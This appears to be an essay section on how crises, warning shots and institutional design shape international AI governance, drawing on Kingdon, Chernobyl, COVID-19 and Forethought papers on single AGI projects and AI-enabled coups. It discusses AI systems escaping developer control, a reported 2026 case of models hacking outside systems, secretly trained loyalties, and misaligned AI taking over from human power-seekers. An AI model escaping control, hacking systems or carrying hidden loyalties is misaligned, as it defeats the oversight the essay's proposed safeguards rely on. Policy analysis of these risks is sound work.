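A crisis that doesn't lead to a settlement may still produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained when this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his theory, policymaking has three streams: the problems people notice, the solutions experts work on, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. Sometimes a policy window opens, giving advocates a brief chance to join the three.

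Suppose in any year there is a 30 per cent chance that the public is paying attention to AI risk, a 30 per cent chance that the politicians in office want to act, and a 50 per cent chance that somebody has a workable proposal. If these are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 4.5 per cent. Advocates who always have a proposal ready double that to 9 per cent without influencing events. A crisis can raise the chance by more, because it increases public attention and political will together.

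ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened such a window. The European Union already had a draft AI Act, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models. Governments had no draft treaty, and their first AI safety summit a year later produced only a non-binding declaration. However, windows are easier to identify afterwards than at the time.

### Chernobyl and COVID-19

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. Soviet leaders admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Yet within five months, during the Cold War, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to warn others about nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance.

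COVID-19 did far more harm but led to less cooperation between governments. Scientists shared data and developed vaccines quickly, but rich countries bought most of the early doses, and the United States and China quarrelled over where the virus came from. Governments agreed in December 2021 to write a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025. The United States did not take part, and nobody has direct authority to enforce it.

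An international body was ready to respond to both Chernobyl and COVID-19 (the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1986 and the World Health Organization in 2020), so having an institution isn't enough. Two differences between the disasters probably mattered more. Investigators could trace the radiation to one reactor, but people still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Governments also give up little by promising to warn their neighbours, whereas sharing vaccines in a pandemic means giving up something their own voters want.

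The Chernobyl treaties did not limit the number or kind of reactors a country could build. A similar response to an AI accident would be a treaty on reporting incidents. That would be useful, but rivals could sign it and keep racing.

### Would governments heed a warning shot?

In AI policy, a "warning shot" is an event that makes the danger of advanced AI obvious without being a global catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* presents the hopeful view that, although governments are bad at acting against hypothetical harms, a pause or compulsory oversight after an incident would be a response to something that has already gone wrong.

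*Warning shots* is more hopeful still, arguing that leaders may act without any disaster once they realise that AI could kill them too. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments quickly took seriously. But governments responded to nuclear weapons by building thousands of them, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

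Other writers doubt that even a disaster would be enough. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people see an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. In the discussion, a reader pointed to the "normalization of deviance", in which near misses make people more complacent because nothing terrible followed. Investigators often find that a series of such near misses preceded an industrial accident.

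*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines particular scenarios. To bring about restraint, an event must come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people, and visibly involve AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and someone must have a policy ready. The likeliest scenarios each seem to fail at least one of these tests:

- **A pandemic started with AI's help.** Investigators might never prove that AI was involved, especially if the culprit used a model on a private computer. Doctors would also use AI to fight the disease, which would strengthen the case for developing it faster.
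- **Military use.** About 80,000 American personnel already use Maven, a system that helps find targets. Officers who see AI work well usually want more of it, and so do their rivals.
- **A cyberattack on vital services.** AI's role would be easier to establish, but governments might respond by buying AI for defence.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and the White House got involved because of the resulting petrol queues. Disruption to daily life apparently draws more attention than technical sophistication.

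The post concludes that nobody should wait for a warning, which suits its support for an immediate halt to frontier AI development. Its examples support that conclusion fairly well, but they leave out the scenario most relevant to a halt, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. Such an event would be hard to blame on a foreign enemy or a criminal. When OpenAI's models hacked outside systems in 2026, the company and the White House did more than deny the problem. OpenAI paused some of its work and the White House obtained a voluntary accord, though these steps fell far short of a binding limit.

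### Why an accident and a breakthrough may have opposite effects

Leaders would learn mainly that AI is dangerous from an accident, and mainly that it is powerful from a breakthrough. A leader prefers a joint pause to building AI alone only if they think the risk of catastrophe is high enough. If winning is worth 10, a catastrophe −30 and a pause 0, they must put that risk above 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent, so a leader who puts it at 20 per cent prefers to build.

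If an accident raises that estimate to 35 per cent, the leader prefers a joint pause. But if the accident also shows that AI is much more powerful than the leader thought, the value of winning might rise to 60. The threshold would then be 60/90, or 67 per cent, and the leader would still want to build.

Government agencies wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model even while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company. Advocates who respond to a breakthrough by stressing how powerful AI has become may therefore encourage a race.

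Even leaders who unite after an accident may not know what to fix. *Will there be warning shots?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) notes that after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong and change their methods. AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to a particular fault, so they may stop the behaviour in tests without removing its cause.

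### Could AI help rivals agree?

AI might make coordination easier in three ways. Better forecasts could persuade rivals that they face the same danger. AI negotiators could search far more possible deals than human diplomats can. And an AI inspector could read two companies' confidential records, report only whether each had kept to a limit, and then be deleted so it couldn't reveal anything else.

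The inspector looks the most valuable. If a mediator has to rely on what each side reports, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, however clever the mediator is. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this. If a buyer and a seller each keep their price limit private, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. An inspector that can check the facts makes some of that information less private.

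But both sides would have to trust the inspector. China and the United States would each be foolish to give their companies' secrets to an AI model that the other country built and runs on its own computers. They could build and examine an inspector together, but they would need a reliable way to show that neither had secretly made it loyal to itself.

AI may also help small groups coordinate before it helps large ones. A dozen executives can use it to collude more easily than millions of voters can use it to agree on how to stop them, and the people with the most computing power will get the best advice. If every faction can easily produce persuasive arguments, listeners may reasonably stop trusting arguments they can't check.

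### The case against a single project

If a crisis united the American government and AI companies, they might merge their work into one project to build AGI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because too few people would hold too much power.

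Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. *AI-enabled coups*, by researchers at Forethought, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could secretly train such a loyalty into them, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use.

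A single project would make all of this easier. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty, and no competitors pushing it to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably also work more closely with the president, because the White House can supervise one project more easily than five.

Suppose each independent group of experts has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. A single group will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one of four finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. The benefit is smaller if all four use the same methods, since they may all miss the same thing.

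The founders of a single project could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies sell its models or forbidding it to lobby. Forethought objects that these would only be policies, which a sufficiently powerful project could ignore. Competing companies, by contrast, have to sell good products to survive.

### The case against many projects

More projects also mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes human control, the chance that at least one of four does is about 19 per cent. Competition may raise each project's risk too, since developers in a close race have less time to take care.

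Forethought replies that governments can regulate the race between Western companies, and that competition can improve safety when customers want safe products or rivals expose each other's faults. It is less sure about the race with China. America might gain a long enough lead by pooling its computing power to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American model.

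Much of this dispute depends on how likely each disaster is. Suppose a merger would halve the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of a human coup from 2 to 7 per cent, and that both would be equally bad. The merger is then worthwhile only if the original risk of an AI takeover is above 10 per cent. Forethought's researchers put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and also doubt that a merger would reduce it much. Someone who puts that risk at 50 per cent could agree with them entirely about coups and still want a single project.

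The two dangers can also make each other worse. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and would have few humans left to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take over from them. Spreading AI widely doesn't remove the risk of a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* points out that as models with strong hacking skills spread, fewer people are needed to disable a country's digital systems at a critical moment.

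### Joint limits without joint control

An elite settlement may be a middle course, in which rivals stay independent but accept common limits on how they compete. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes more joint control, designed to prevent any one country from dominating. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, based the plan on Intelsat, an organisation that many countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

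The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founding countries would share 15 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block these but not pass them alone. Even with the support of all eight other founders, it would have 67 per cent of the votes, barely enough to meet the two-thirds threshold.

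Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model. In the simplest form of this technique, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country knows one point on the line. Any two countries could use their points to work out the line, and therefore the key, but one country alone could not. With a more complicated curve, the founders could require six of the nine countries to cooperate.

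This protects a stored model better than a running one, because someone normally has to reassemble a model to use it. MacAskill therefore proposes kill switches that let the leaders of each founder shut down the data centres, but admits that America might refuse.

Members would need permission to train very large models outside the project, which would reduce racing among them. China could join and buy a share, but not as a founder. China would probably see the project as a rival bloc and keep racing. MacAskill called the plan tentative and has since become more doubtful about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the safety problem.

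Forethought's earlier paper suggests lighter arrangements, such as keeping several developers but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This could slow a race if the body can detect unapproved training. Competitors could still expose a plot, but whoever controls the approvals could give them only to a favoured developer. A published standard that applies equally to every developer would make favouritism easier to spot.

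Another proposal would require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals would never be much more than a year behind. This would make it harder for one company to dominate, but it would also shorten the lead that a careful company could use to slow down, and give thieves more copies to steal. The proposal would be safer if combined with an approval rule than on its own.

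America and China could also keep their own developers and agree to the same limit on AI capability, with inspectors to check compliance. Neither would have to trust the other with control of a shared project, and if the inspections worked, neither would gain by racing past the limit. But AI below the limit might still be powerful enough for a government to use against its own people. Preventing that would take independent developers, courts and legislatures within each country, even if the two governments trusted each other.
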